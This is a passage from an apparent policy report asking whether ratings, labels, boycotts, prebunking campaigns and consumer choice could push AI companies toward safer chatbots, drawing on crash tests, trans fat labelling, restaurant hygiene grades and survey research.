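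Fewer than 20% of vehicles earned a good rating in an IIHS crash test in 1995, but virtually all of them did by 2012, according to an IIHS report quoted in Collision Repair Magazine's *Small Overlap, Big Difference*. Buyers could no longer use the test to tell cars apart, so IIHS introduced a harder one in 2012, in which the barrier overlaps only 25% of the front. Carmakers redesigned their vehicles again. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* covers 36 models that IIHS tested after they were redesigned, and those with more extensive changes generally held up better. In three cases, though, a heavily reinforced cabin made the car stop more abruptly, and the risk of injury rose because the belts and airbags did not compensate for the harder stop.

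Drivers of better-rated cars are more likely to survive a frontal crash. Citing 14 years of crash data, the Highway Loss Data Institute, a sister organisation of IIHS, reports that drivers of cars rated good in the original test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) puts the difference at 12% for the harder test. A smaller difference is to be expected, because by 2012 even cars that did badly in the new test had usually passed the old one.

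Careful drivers may prefer highly rated cars, which would make those cars look safer than they are. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Monfort, 2023) partly addresses this by counting deaths per police-reported crash, so that drivers who rarely crash do not improve a car's figures. It may not fully account for drivers who crash at lower speeds.

It is harder to work out how much of the improvement in cars the ratings caused. IIHS estimates that its tests have saved nearly 50,000 lives, including 18,224 through a side-impact test introduced in 2003. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how cars would have improved without the tests, and IIHS is judging its own programme. Federal safety standards have applied since 1968 and explain part of the progress. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* credits government mandates,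 manufacturers' voluntary commitments and independent ratings with speeding up safer design. Still, carmakers kept improving on exactly the tests that IIHS published, so they were probably paying attention to the ratings.

Published tests can lead companies to neglect what the tests don't measure. Front-seat safety in cars improved a great deal because most crash tests measured it, according to an expert quoted in The Autopian's *A New Crash Test Is Kicking Automakers’ Butts*. When IIHS added a dummy in the back seat to its original test in 2022, many new vehicles did poorly, and some manufacturers had to redesign their rear seats. An AI company could likewise train its chatbot to do well on a published test of short conversations about suicide but leave it unreliable several hours into a conversation.

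### Trans fat on the label

Artificial trans fat increases the risk of heart disease. Most of it came from partially hydrogenated oil, a vegetable oil that manufacturers hardened for baking and frying. Buyers couldn't taste whether a food contained trans fat, and until 2006 US food labels did not have to state the amount.

In May 2003 a campaigner, Stephen Joseph, sued Kraft over the trans fat in Oreo cookies. The lawsuit became front-page news, and Kraft agreed to remove the fat, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Trans-fat crusader sharpens focus for next battle* (2005). Two months after the lawsuit, the FDA announced a rule requiring food labels to list trans fat. The agency could hardly have written the rule in two months, so Kraft probably already expected that it would soon have to print the amount of trans fat on its packets.

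*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies of food labels from 11 countries. In the three studies that measured artificial trans fat in products, labelling reduced it by 64.3% (plausible range 37.5% to 91.1%). In four studies, sodium in products fell by 8.9%. Labels had no significant effect on the calories, saturated fat or sugar in products, though few studies measured these. Dariush Mozaffarian, who led the research, suggests in Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018) that companies can change additives more easily than ingredients that occur naturally in food.

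Shoppers also responded to labels, but less strongly, consuming 6.6% fewer calories and 10.6% less total fat across all types of label. Many of the studies were not randomised, and a pooled figure based on three of them is fragile, but the gap between these percentages and the 64.3% for companies suggests that companies may sometimes react to a label more strongly than their customers do.

Companies reduced trans fat in some products much more than in others. Otite, Jacobson and colleagues (2013), in *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods*, followed 270 products that contained at least 0.5 g of trans fat per serving in 2007. By 2011, 66% of them contained less, and the average had fallen from 1.9 g to 0.9 g. The average for Kellogg's products fell from 2.3 g to 0.3 g, while the average for General Mills' fell only from 1.9 g to 1.4 g. The annual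 reduction also shrank, from 30% in the first year to 3% in the last. Thirteen products contained more trans fat in 2011 than in 2007.

The rule had a loophole that let companies print "0 g" of trans fat on anything with less than 0.5 g per serving. Of the 146 products that fell below that line, half still contained partially hydrogenated oil. *Prevalence of Partially Hydrogenated Oils in US Packaged Foods, 2012* (Clapp, Curtis et al., 2014) found the oil in 9% of 4,340 top-selling products, and 84% of those carried a "0 g" label. A person who ate several servings could consume a significant amount of trans fat without knowing it. Every category in the study also included products without the oil, so the companies still using it could have removed it.

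Labels were only one of the pressures on manufacturers, so the fall in trans fat consumption can't be credited to labelling alone. Research linking trans fat to heart disease had been accumulating since the early 1990s, and campaigners sued both companies and government agencies. *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010* reports that the share of Americans living where local rules restricted partially hydrogenated oil in restaurants grew from about 3% in 2007 to 20% in 2010. The FDA estimates that trans fat consumption fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012, before the agency acted against the oil directly. In 2015 it finalised its decision that the oil was no longer "generally recognized as safe," which largely ended its use (Mondaq, a legal news site, summarises the decision).

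*The Demise of Artificial Trans Fat* (Wootan, Amico and colleagues, 2021), a history of these rules by several people who had campaigned for them, concludes that a campaign for a policy can also educate the public. Laroia and Slaiman instead expect education to come first and consumer demand to then lead to safer products.

### Restaurant hygiene grades

Inspectors in Los Angeles County had scored restaurants for years, but customers rarely saw the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in the window. The rule took effect in January 1998, although cities could choose whether to adopt it.

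Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* compared 13,544 restaurants before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards in 1998. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B. Scores rose nearly as much in cities where displaying the card was voluntary. This may mean that a standard grade is enough to make restaurants compete on hygiene, although owners may have expected display to become compulsory, as it did in most cities.

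Inspectors may have become more lenient once a low grade could drive away a restaurant's customers, so higher scores alone don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital records and found that admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. This became one of the most cited findings in favour of public disclosure.

Jin and Leslie's finding that restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness in Los Angeles has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected hospital data going back to 1983. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California shortly before the grades began, so admissions were already falling from an unusually high level. When Ho and colleagues applied Jin and Leslie's method to nearby counties without grades, they found the same apparent benefit.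 In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, but accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was not significant. They suggested that the Los Angeles rule may also have affected neighbouring counties.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the scores or the revenue, so the evidence that customers paid attention to the grades still stands. But without the hospital result, the scores may have risen only because inspectors were lenient. Similarly, if an AI company's safety score rises after publication, somebody needs to check whether fewer users come to harm.

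### Why boycotts work through the news

A boycott threatens a company's sales without giving buyers a new way to judge its products. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, by the sociologist Brayden King (2011), studies boycotts of American corporations between 1990 and 2005. It distinguishes market disruption, measured by the fall in a company's share price, from mediated disruption, in which news coverage damages the company's image.

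He cites earlier research which found that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts won some concession. But only 9% of the boycotts he studied were about problems with a product, and a company can make a concession without changing its product. In 2001, for example, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition accused Toyota of using a racial stereotype in an advertisement, and Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. Burger King, which faced a boycott in 1990 over television programmes it sponsored, paid for newspaper advertisements defending its support for "traditional American values."

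King's earlier *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) found that companies were most likely to concede when a boycott received heavy media coverage, and that this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined. The 2011 study found that public demonstrations and celebrity supporters attracted coverage but did not make the share price fall further. King told Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* in 2017 that a typical boycott has little effect on sales, partly because people keep their habits and partly because many boycotters were never customers.

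News coverage of a boycott can be misleading about sales, as it was with the food company Goya. In July 2020 its chief executive praised President Trump, which angered many Latino leaders, whose communities were its main customers. Others urged people to buy Goya in support, in what was called a "buycott." Of more than 1,500 news stories with Goya in the headline, only 18 mentioned the buycott, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* (2023).

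Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, used the shopping records of 33,486 households to measure the effect of the boycott and buycott of Goya. Goya's sales rose by 22%, and by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, but the gain disappeared within three weeks. Latino customers did not buy less, and some were loyal to products with no close substitute, such as Goya's adobo seasoning. More people could also join the buycott than the boycott, since anyone could buy a can of beans but only the 7% of American households that bought Goya regularly could stop.

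Goya is an unusual case because political supporters rushed to defend it and its family owners had no outside shareholders. But Tuchman found a similar result for the streaming service Spotify, whose subscriber numbers kept growing through a boycott. Spotify is more like a chatbot because it also sells subscriptions and stores its users' personal history.

Customers do sometimes leave in large numbers. Bud Light, one of Bregman's examples of an easy boycott, lost its place as the best-selling beer in the United States in 2023. But the boycotters objected to a promotion with a transgender influencer, so the brewer could not have won them back by changing the beer. Similarly, the ChatGPT boycott's main demand concerns political donations, so making ChatGPT safer would not meet it.

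News coverage can matter more than lost sales because it also reaches the company's investors, staff, business customers and regulators. Managers see bad headlines long before they can tell whether sales will recover, and a concession may be the quickest way to stop the coverage. In the formula for when a safeguard pays, coverage therefore adds more to the legal and regulatory cost (L) and to the loss of staff and investment than to the number of customers at stake (N).

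King's evidence is limited because journalists may give more coverage to boycotts that already look likely to succeed. He also suggested in 2017 that, with so many boycotts competing for attention, companies might do better to "wait it out." A company that expects coverage to end within a week has little reason to spend months changing its product.

### What the successes have in common

In the food, car and restaurant cases, someone outside the companies set a standard measure for comparing products, whether in grams of trans fat, crash ratings or inspection scores. Independent testers rated the cars and county inspectors scored the restaurants, while US food manufacturers declared their own trans fat figures under FDA rules. A standard measure helped separate companies that had improved their products from those that only said so. Where buyers could see the results, it also let customers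 worried about crashes switch from a poorly rated car to a good one. AI companies can advertise their chatbots as safe without any such measure, and independent safety ratings would provide one only if buyers saw and trusted them.

The British salt programme shows that companies can make products safer even when buyers don't see the safety measurements, provided that a regulator does. Companies reduced the salt in products whose buyers were, if anything, moving towards saltier food. A target for a whole category helps because a baker has less reason to fear losing customers by cutting salt if rival bakers are cutting it too.

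This difference affects which remedy suits each AI defect. Invented facts resemble trans fat, since users gain nothing from them. Publishing error rates could therefore make companies compete to lower them, if they know how. Flattery resembles salt, because many people enjoy it. Some users might even choose the chatbot with the worst rating, so a limit on all companies would probably work better than a label. Protection for minors is closer to the crash tests, since parents would pay attention to a rating and an independent tester could check the protection by posing as a child.

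In each case, regulators also had some power to make companies act. Restaurants faced inspectors, food companies faced lawsuits and a possible ban, and carmakers had to meet federal standards however buyers reacted to the ratings. IIHS stopped testing the strength of car roofs in 2022 because the government had adopted a similar requirement. A voluntary rating can therefore show regulators that a standard is achievable. Clapp and colleagues did the same for trans fat by finding that every food category already had products without partially hydrogenated oil.

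The measures also needed someone to keep them up to date. The "0 g" rule let companies stop just short of removing the hazard, whereas IIHS kept introducing harder tests. It could do so for decades partly because it is funded by insurers, who save money when crashes injure fewer people. An AI tester that relied on a single legal settlement would not have that security. The truth campaign relied on one, and most of its payments ended. An AI tester would also have to update its tests much faster than IIHS did. The first IIHS test took 17 years to become too easy for new cars, but AI companies release new models several times a year and could train them on any test conversations that became public.

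## Do prebunking results hold outside the experiment?

A published safety rating can help people choose a chatbot, but it does little for someone already talking to one that flatters them. A campaign could help those people through prebunking, which teaches people to recognise manipulation. Psychologists have tested the method on tens of thousands of people, mostly against misleading news and social media posts. It works well when researchers ask people to identify a technique they have just learned. The effect shrinks, and sometimes disappears, as the test becomes more like ordinary life.

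### How inoculation works

Inoculation theory dates from the 1960s, when the psychologist William McGuire compared persuasion to infection. A vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ so that it can fight the real one, and McGuire thought a weakened argument could prepare people to resist a stronger one. Current versions have three steps:

1. A warning tells people that someone may try to manipulate them, which gives them a reason to pay attention.
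2. A weakened example shows the manipulation in a harmless or silly form.
3. A refutation explains why the example is misleading and how to recognise others like it.

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) tested a 19-second Instagram advertisement in Britain that warned viewers about posts that play on their emotions. The advertisement used the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as a weakened example of such posts.

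Some inoculations refute a single claim, for example by warning readers about a petition that wrongly suggests scientists disagree about the cause of global warming. Others teach people to recognize a misleading technique, such as the false dichotomy, which presents two options as if they were the only ones. A headline might claim, for instance, that a country must choose between better schools and less crime. One lesson about a technique can cover many messages, and the teacher doesn't have to know in advance which false claims will spread. That suits chatbots, because they word their answers differently for every user.

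Refuting a specific claim may work better than teaching people about manipulation techniques, though. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, cite a meta-analysis in which it had larger effects. But in *Testing the Efficacy of Attitudinal Inoculation Videos to Enhance COVID-19 Vaccine Acceptance*, videos about misleading rhetoric, videos about false facts and videos combining the two all helped, with no significant difference between them.

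Inoculations also differ in how much time and effort they take. In the online game Bad News, which takes about 15 minutes, the player is a fake-news creator who gathers followers by impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and using four other techniques. Players have started it more than a million times. The UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization support Go Viral!, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. People have to choose to play a game, but a campaign can show a short video to anyone who uses YouTube or Instagram, so videos are the more realistic model for a mass campaign about AI.

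### Laboratory results and a test on YouTube

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known experiments on prebunking videos, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They made five videos, each about 90 seconds long, on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks. In six laboratory studies, 6,464 Americans watched either one of these videos or a video about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, each randomly shown in either a manipulative version or a neutral one on the same subject.

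People who had watched an inoculation video were better at telling the manipulative posts from the neutral ones, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations depending on the video. In the first study of the emotional language video, the improvement was 0.49 standard deviations, which means the average viewer did better than about 69% of the comparison group.

The effect was weaker on measures closer to behaviour. For willingness to share posts, the same video produced an improvement of 0.21 standard deviations, which puts the average viewer ahead of about 58% of the comparison group. The videos on incoherence and scapegoating did not significantly improve people's sharing decisions.

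Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube in the United States. About 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed a random 30% of them a headline and asked which manipulation technique it contained, if any. They had four answers to choose from. The researchers compared 11,432 answers from viewers with 11,200 from similar users who had not seen the videos.

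Viewers chose the right answer about 5% more often, a median of 18.4 hours after watching. The effect was 0.09 on the researchers' scale, just below the 0.10 they had set in advance as the smallest effect worth having. The false dichotomy video did better (0.13) than the emotional language video (0.05), although the latter had done well in the laboratory.

A watched video cost about five cents, so the campaign paid roughly a dollar for each additional person who answered correctly the next day. That is cheap, but the correct answer to each viewer's question was the name of the technique in the video they had seen, so some may have picked it because it was familiar. Only about 4% of the viewers who received a question answered it, and they may have been more attentive than the rest.

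### Spotting a trick without being asked

In all of these tests, researchers tell people that a post may contain manipulation and ask them to find it. People don't get that prompt in ordinary life. Educational psychologists call the difficulty of applying a lesson in a new setting the transfer problem. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether inoculation overcomes it.

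Researchers built a simulated social media feed and asked people to use it as they normally would. Partway through, participants had to watch either Roozenbeek and colleagues' emotional language video or an unrelated one. The researchers recorded which posts people liked and shared and how long they spent on each. They ran four experiments with different feed content and 3,832 participants in total.

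When the feed contained real tweets, the video made almost no difference to how people treated emotional posts. It also did not reduce sharing when the feed contained invented posts that used all five manipulation techniques. It worked only when every post was invented and dealt with the technique in the video, and it then reduced the sharing of manipulative posts by just 0.16 standard deviations.

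The results for real tweets are weaker evidence against prebunking than they seem, because an emotional tweet is not necessarily manipulative. Someone who had learned the lesson well might still share an angry post about a real injustice. That explanation fits the experiment with five techniques less well, because its emotional posts came from the earlier studies in which inoculation had worked. A few posts of other kinds apparently stopped people from applying what they had learned.

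An earlier British experiment had a better result. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed 2,430 people real misinformation posts on a simulated platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the posts more than labelling them as false did. Unlike Wang and colleagues, who looked at emotional language, this study looked at misinformation. Inoculation can therefore change behaviour in a feed, but campaigners can't assume that a video that did well in a quiz will do so.

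### How long the effect lasts

An advertisement about chatbots would have to affect conversations weeks later. Maertens and colleagues measured how quickly inoculation wears off in five experiments with 11,759 participants. They tested a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, the Bad News game, and a video about emotional language. The table gives the difference between inoculated people and a comparison group, in standard deviations.

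| Format | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text refuting a claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | | 0.23 |

Among people who read only the misleading petition, the estimated share of climate scientists who agree that humans are causing global warming fell from 84% to 80%. Among those who read the inoculation first, it rose from 85% to 92%. Some of this advantage remained a month later, although one of the two statistical methods used found only weak evidence of this.

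The evidence on videos is less consistent. The video in the table kept most of its effect for 29 days, but Maertens and colleagues also write that the effects of games and videos lost significance within two weeks unless people received a reminder. Earlier research on the same emotional language video found that its effect faded within 48 hours. Maertens and colleagues also found that answering test questions helps people remember the lesson, which may partly explain the inconsistency. Viewers of an advertisement don't normally get a test afterwards.

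Memory was the best predictor of whether inoculation lasted. Some participants watched a second video nine days after the first. At 29 days, the effect was 0.44 if the second video repeated how to recognise emotional manipulation, 0.26 if it only repeated the warning about the threat of misinformation, and 0.23 for people who had no reminder. A campaign about AI would therefore gain more by repeating one practical lesson than by reminding people that chatbots are dangerous.

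The Instagram study appears to contradict this pattern of forgetting. One to ten days after the ad, Van der Linden and colleagues asked users a two-choice question about whether a headline was manipulative. About 60% of those who had watched the ad answered correctly, compared with 38% of those who had not. Five months later the figures were 66% and 44%, so the gap had not shrunk.

A 19-second video is unlikely to have such a lasting effect, and the result could also be explained by how the researchers collected answers. They counted people as having seen the ad only if they had watched at least half of it, which selected for people who paid attention. These people were also much more willing to answer. To collect 403 answers from each group, the researchers had to target about 188,000 users who had not seen the ad but only 45,000 who had. The people who answered in the two groups may therefore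 have differed before the study began.

Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including that Instagram does not allow true random assignment. The follow-up probably reached different people from the original poll. Viewers who chose to watch and answer did better than others, but the study can't show how much of the gap the ad caused.

### What people share on a real platform

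Inoculation is of limited use if people go on sharing the same misleading posts. Testing this requires data on behaviour, which social media companies rarely release, so Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) collected public posts on Twitter (now X) for *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. They identified 967,640 accounts that followed people who had posted misinformation, then used advertising to show some of them a 30-second version of the emotional language video and others a video about how children learn.

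The video had no detectable effect. In the 2021 study, about 0.47% of the links each group posted led to unreliable websites. In the larger 2022 study, people in the inoculation group did not post or repost angry, fearful or sad content any less often. The few significant differences were the opposite of what the video was meant to produce, and about as many would be expected by chance.

However, most of the targeted people never saw the video. To protect privacy, Twitter limited ad delivery to about 30% of the accounts on a list, and only about a quarter of those received an ad. Roozenbeek and colleagues estimate that about 7.5% of the accounts could have seen the video. If it had made those people share 10% less misinformation, the average for the whole group would have fallen by less than 1%, which would be very hard to detect in such data. The study therefore doesn't show that inoculation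 has no effect on sharing.

The study does give reason for caution about other field studies. When the researchers compared posts from one hour before and after the campaign began, then three hours, then longer periods, they got different and sometimes opposite results, all statistically significant. A researcher free to choose the period after seeing the results could have reported a success.

Google has used prebunking more widely than any other company. Its Jigsaw unit, which works on online harms, helped make the 2022 videos and has run campaigns in Germany and in Central and Eastern Europe. Its largest campaign, before the European Parliament elections of June 2024, reached more than 120 million YouTube users with videos about scapegoating, quotes or images taken out of context, and personal attacks. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Video inoculation against election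 misinformation across 12 EU nations*, report that YouTube's own surveys found an average improvement of 1.53%. They say this would correspond to about 9% in a laboratory, but the smaller figure is the relevant one for a campaign.

### Other countries and older people

Most research on inoculation has used American participants, and viewers elsewhere may react differently. Three months after the vote, Biddlestone and colleagues tested the election videos on 19,735 people aged 45 or over in 12 countries, from Ireland to Romania. The comparison group watched highlights of Lionel Messi's football career.

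The videos worked across these countries, but some effects were small, with a range of about 0.08 to 0.38 standard deviations. People who watched the 50-second scapegoating video were 0.08 standard deviations better at judging which posts were manipulative, which means the average viewer did better than about 53% of the comparison group. The 20-second version made no significant difference on the same measure. Short advertisements are cheaper and easier to place, but they may leave out too much of the lesson.

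The scapegoating video significantly improved judgement only among people with moderate or high political tolerance and among those willing to share it with friends. It may therefore have done least for the viewers campaigners most want to reach. The researchers also excluded nearly 30% of respondents for failing attention checks, but an advertiser cannot exclude inattentive people, who still use the product.

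Evidence from outside Europe and North America is mixed. Biddlestone and colleagues cite one Indian study in which inoculation improved people's judgement and another in which it had no effect. Within the United States, the 2022 laboratory results held for people of different politics, ages and levels of education. Organisers of a national campaign in one wealthy country could reasonably expect similar effects across its population, but they would have to test the message again before using it abroad.

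### Better judgement or more suspicion?

People can catch more misleading posts by getting better at telling them from true ones or by becoming more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory distinguishes the first, an improvement in discrimination, from the second, a change in response bias.

Suppose that a group of readers judges equal numbers of misleading and true posts before and after training. These figures are invented.

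| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts flagged as misleading | 70% | 80% |
| True posts wrongly flagged as misleading | 30% | 40% |
| All posts judged correctly | 70% | 70% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.05 | 1.09 |

The training looks successful to anyone who checks only the first row. But the readers also flag more true posts, and they are right no more often than before. The usual measure of discrimination, called d-prime, takes both rows into account:

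**d′ = z(misleading posts flagged) − z(true posts flagged)**

The function z converts a percentage into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0. Before training, d′ is 0.5244 − (−0.5244), or 1.05. After training, it is 0.8416 − (−0.2533), or 1.09. If the readers had learned nothing and had only become more suspicious, flagging 40% of true posts, they would have flagged about 79% of the misleading ones. General suspicion therefore accounts for nearly nine of the ten percentage points they gained.

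The harm from this suspicion depends on how common misleading posts are. If 100 posts in 1,000 are misleading, the trained readers catch 10 more of them but wrongly reject 90 more true ones.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, argue that this happened with Bad News and Go Viral!. They reanalysed data from five published papers. Their measure of discrimination runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement, and does not depend on how suspicious people are. Among 13,564 people who played Bad News, discrimination rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, while their tendency to rate all news as false increased by much more. In a smaller experiment, discrimination did not improve significantly, but suspicion again rose.

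One of the Go Viral! studies looks more favourable, since discrimination increased from 0.86 to 0.89 among players, but it also increased from 0.84 to 0.86 in the comparison group, perhaps because both groups improved with practice. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham conclude that the games mostly make players more distrustful when researchers use comparable true and false items. They think this could be worse than believing some falsehoods. For instance, someone who rejects sound evidence about vaccines may do more harm than someone who believes that phone masts cause COVID-19.

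Defenders of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, in which Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) pooled 33 experiments involving 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious or more credulous overall.

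This has not settled the dispute, because *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, an analysis of 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, reaches the opposite conclusion. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve people's ability to tell true information from false, but made them more inclined to call information false. Paying people for correct answers did improve that ability.

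In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute, Stafford points out that Simchon and colleagues used only studies from their own research group. If those studies share a flaw, such as misleading posts that are unrealistically easy to recognise, combining 33 of them won't remove it. Stafford still sees the new analysis as a reason to think better of inoculation.

He also counts a study by Emma Hoes, one of the two political scientists who tested the effect of warnings about AI catastrophe, as evidence against inoculation. The study gives that claim little support, because the existing methods it tested were fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland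 and Hong Kong. The methods reduced false beliefs but also made people more sceptical, including about accurate information.

The result is weak evidence about carefully designed inoculation videos, but it matters for a campaign about AI. School lessons and news stories about deceptive chatbots are closer to the methods that Hoes and colleagues tested than to a 90-second video.

The evidence for videos is better than for games. In Biddlestone and colleagues' 12-country study, viewers rated manipulative posts as more manipulative but did not rate neutral ones differently, as would be expected if they had learned to recognise manipulation. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, raises the possibility that some of the suspicion found in other studies comes from how those studies were designed.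 A well-made video probably improves judgement slightly without adding much distrust.

However, the two largest field tests, on YouTube and Instagram, can't confirm this. Their polls included only manipulative headlines, so they couldn't measure whether viewers had also become more suspicious of honest news.

### Why chatbots are a harder case

None of these trials tested whether people could resist a chatbot. The participants judged headlines and short posts, usually written so that the manipulation was visible in the wording. Flattery from a chatbot often isn't. "Your business plan is strong" could be sycophantic or useful, depending on whether the plan is good. A user who has learned to watch for praise still has to work out whether it is deserved, which is what they asked the chatbot.

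This makes the response-bias objection more serious for AI than for news. An advertisement about flattery could lead users to dismiss all praise from a chatbot, including accurate praise, or to ignore sound advice to see a doctor. If a trial measured only how often people recognised flattery, this effect would count as a success.

A chatbot also has more chances to persuade someone than a headline in a feed does, because it can respond to each doubt the user raises, over hours or months. Someone who remembers the lesson at the start may no longer apply it after a hundred friendly messages. It would be unreasonable to rely on a remembered advertisement to protect children or users in a suicidal crisis, who need a safeguard in the product.

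Invented facts involve no technique to recognise, so a campaign could instead teach people to look up a court ruling before relying on it. The results on memory suggest that one simple instruction, repeated often, has the best chance of being remembered. For fake images and recordings made with AI, a campaign could likewise teach people to check who published them. That advice does not go out of date as the software improves, unlike advice to look for odd hands or unnatural speech.

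A convincing trial of prebunking against sycophancy would randomly assign people to watch an inoculation video or an unrelated one. Some weeks later, they would ask a chatbot for advice on several plans, some good and some bad, without knowing that the researchers had set it to praise every plan. The researchers would then compare how often each group went ahead with the bad plans and how often it gave up the good ones. This would test whether the video's lesson carries over to chatbot conversations, whether people remember it, and whether it makes them too suspicious of praise for good plans. It would also measure decisions instead of quiz answers.

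### What prebunking could change at a company

Every study described here measured users' answers, ratings, likes or posts. None measured whether a company changed its product, so the research cannot show that prebunking leads to safer model behaviour.

Roozenbeek and colleagues ran their experiment on YouTube partly because other researchers had found that its recommendations tended to lead viewers to extremist "gurus" who use the techniques explained in the prebunking videos. The experiment changed what viewers knew but did not address what YouTube recommended to them. Jigsaw staff were among the researchers on the YouTube experiment, and Google also paid for the Instagram study, according to the funding statement for *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*.

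That doesn't make the findings wrong. Researchers from the same group, including a Google employee, also published the disappointing results from Twitter. But it fits the pattern that worries Chater and Loewenstein, in which a company helps individuals cope with a problem its own product may contribute to.

Prebunking could still influence companies if it helped users connect a fault with a particular product. An advertisement showing two named chatbots responding to the same bad plan would do this, but a general lesson that chatbots flatter people would not. The advertisement's makers would need accurate, current tests to defend the comparison, and would have to replace the advertisement whenever either company released a new model.

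Prebunking may be better suited to arguments that companies make about themselves, because AI companies' arguments against regulation are fewer and more predictable than the things a chatbot might tell its users. Zulkiewicz, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Anti-industry beliefs and attitudes mediate the effect of culturally tailored anti-smoking messages* that anti-industry tobacco advertising is a form of inoculation, since it prepares people to resist the industry's marketing. Campaigners could, for example, refute in advance the claim that parental controls make a legal duty unnecessary. This would resemble the climate text, which refuted one claim and had longer-lasting effects than the game.

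Such messages would work through politics, by making voters and legislators harder to reassure. The experiment on alcohol and sugary drinks, which included prebunking, gives little reason to expect much from a single message, but research on memory suggests that repeating it might help.

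## Do users choose and pay for safer AI?

Teaching people to recognise flattery puts no pressure on a company's sales unless some of them then choose a safer product. Worry about AI is common. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September survey of 2,140 US adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and 8% said too slowly. In February, 63% gave the same answer in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

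AI use has grown anyway. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 21% of Americans used AI every day in their personal lives in November 2025, up from 14% that April, and the share who never used it in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38%. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) again found in March that Americans were using AI more and that their opinion of it had worsened.

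These views are consistent with this behavior. Someone who fears losing their job to AI doesn't make it any safer by cancelling a chatbot subscription. In the AP-NORC survey, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Such worries could help a campaign in politics, but they are weak evidence about which chatbot people will pick.

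### What people would pay for privacy

The most detailed evidence on whether users will pay for protection is about privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. In a discrete-choice experiment, each person chose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans, with the option to reject both. The plans varied at random in price, whether human reviewers read conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

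Zou's method assumes that a plan's appeal is a weighted sum of its features:

**appeal = a × human review + b × training + c × sponsored answers + d × price + random variation**

Human review, training and sponsored answers each count as 1 if the plan includes them and 0 if not. Zou estimated the weights a to d from people's choices. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight on price gives the monthly amount people would pay to avoid the feature. For example, each extra dollar lowered the chance that people chose a plan by about one percentage point, while a promise of no human review raised it by 11.6 points, so the promise was worth about $11 a month.

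| Promise | Average value per month | Non-sensitive tasks | Highly sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | $9.45 | $15.24 |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | About the same | About the same |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | $2.42 | $4.35 |

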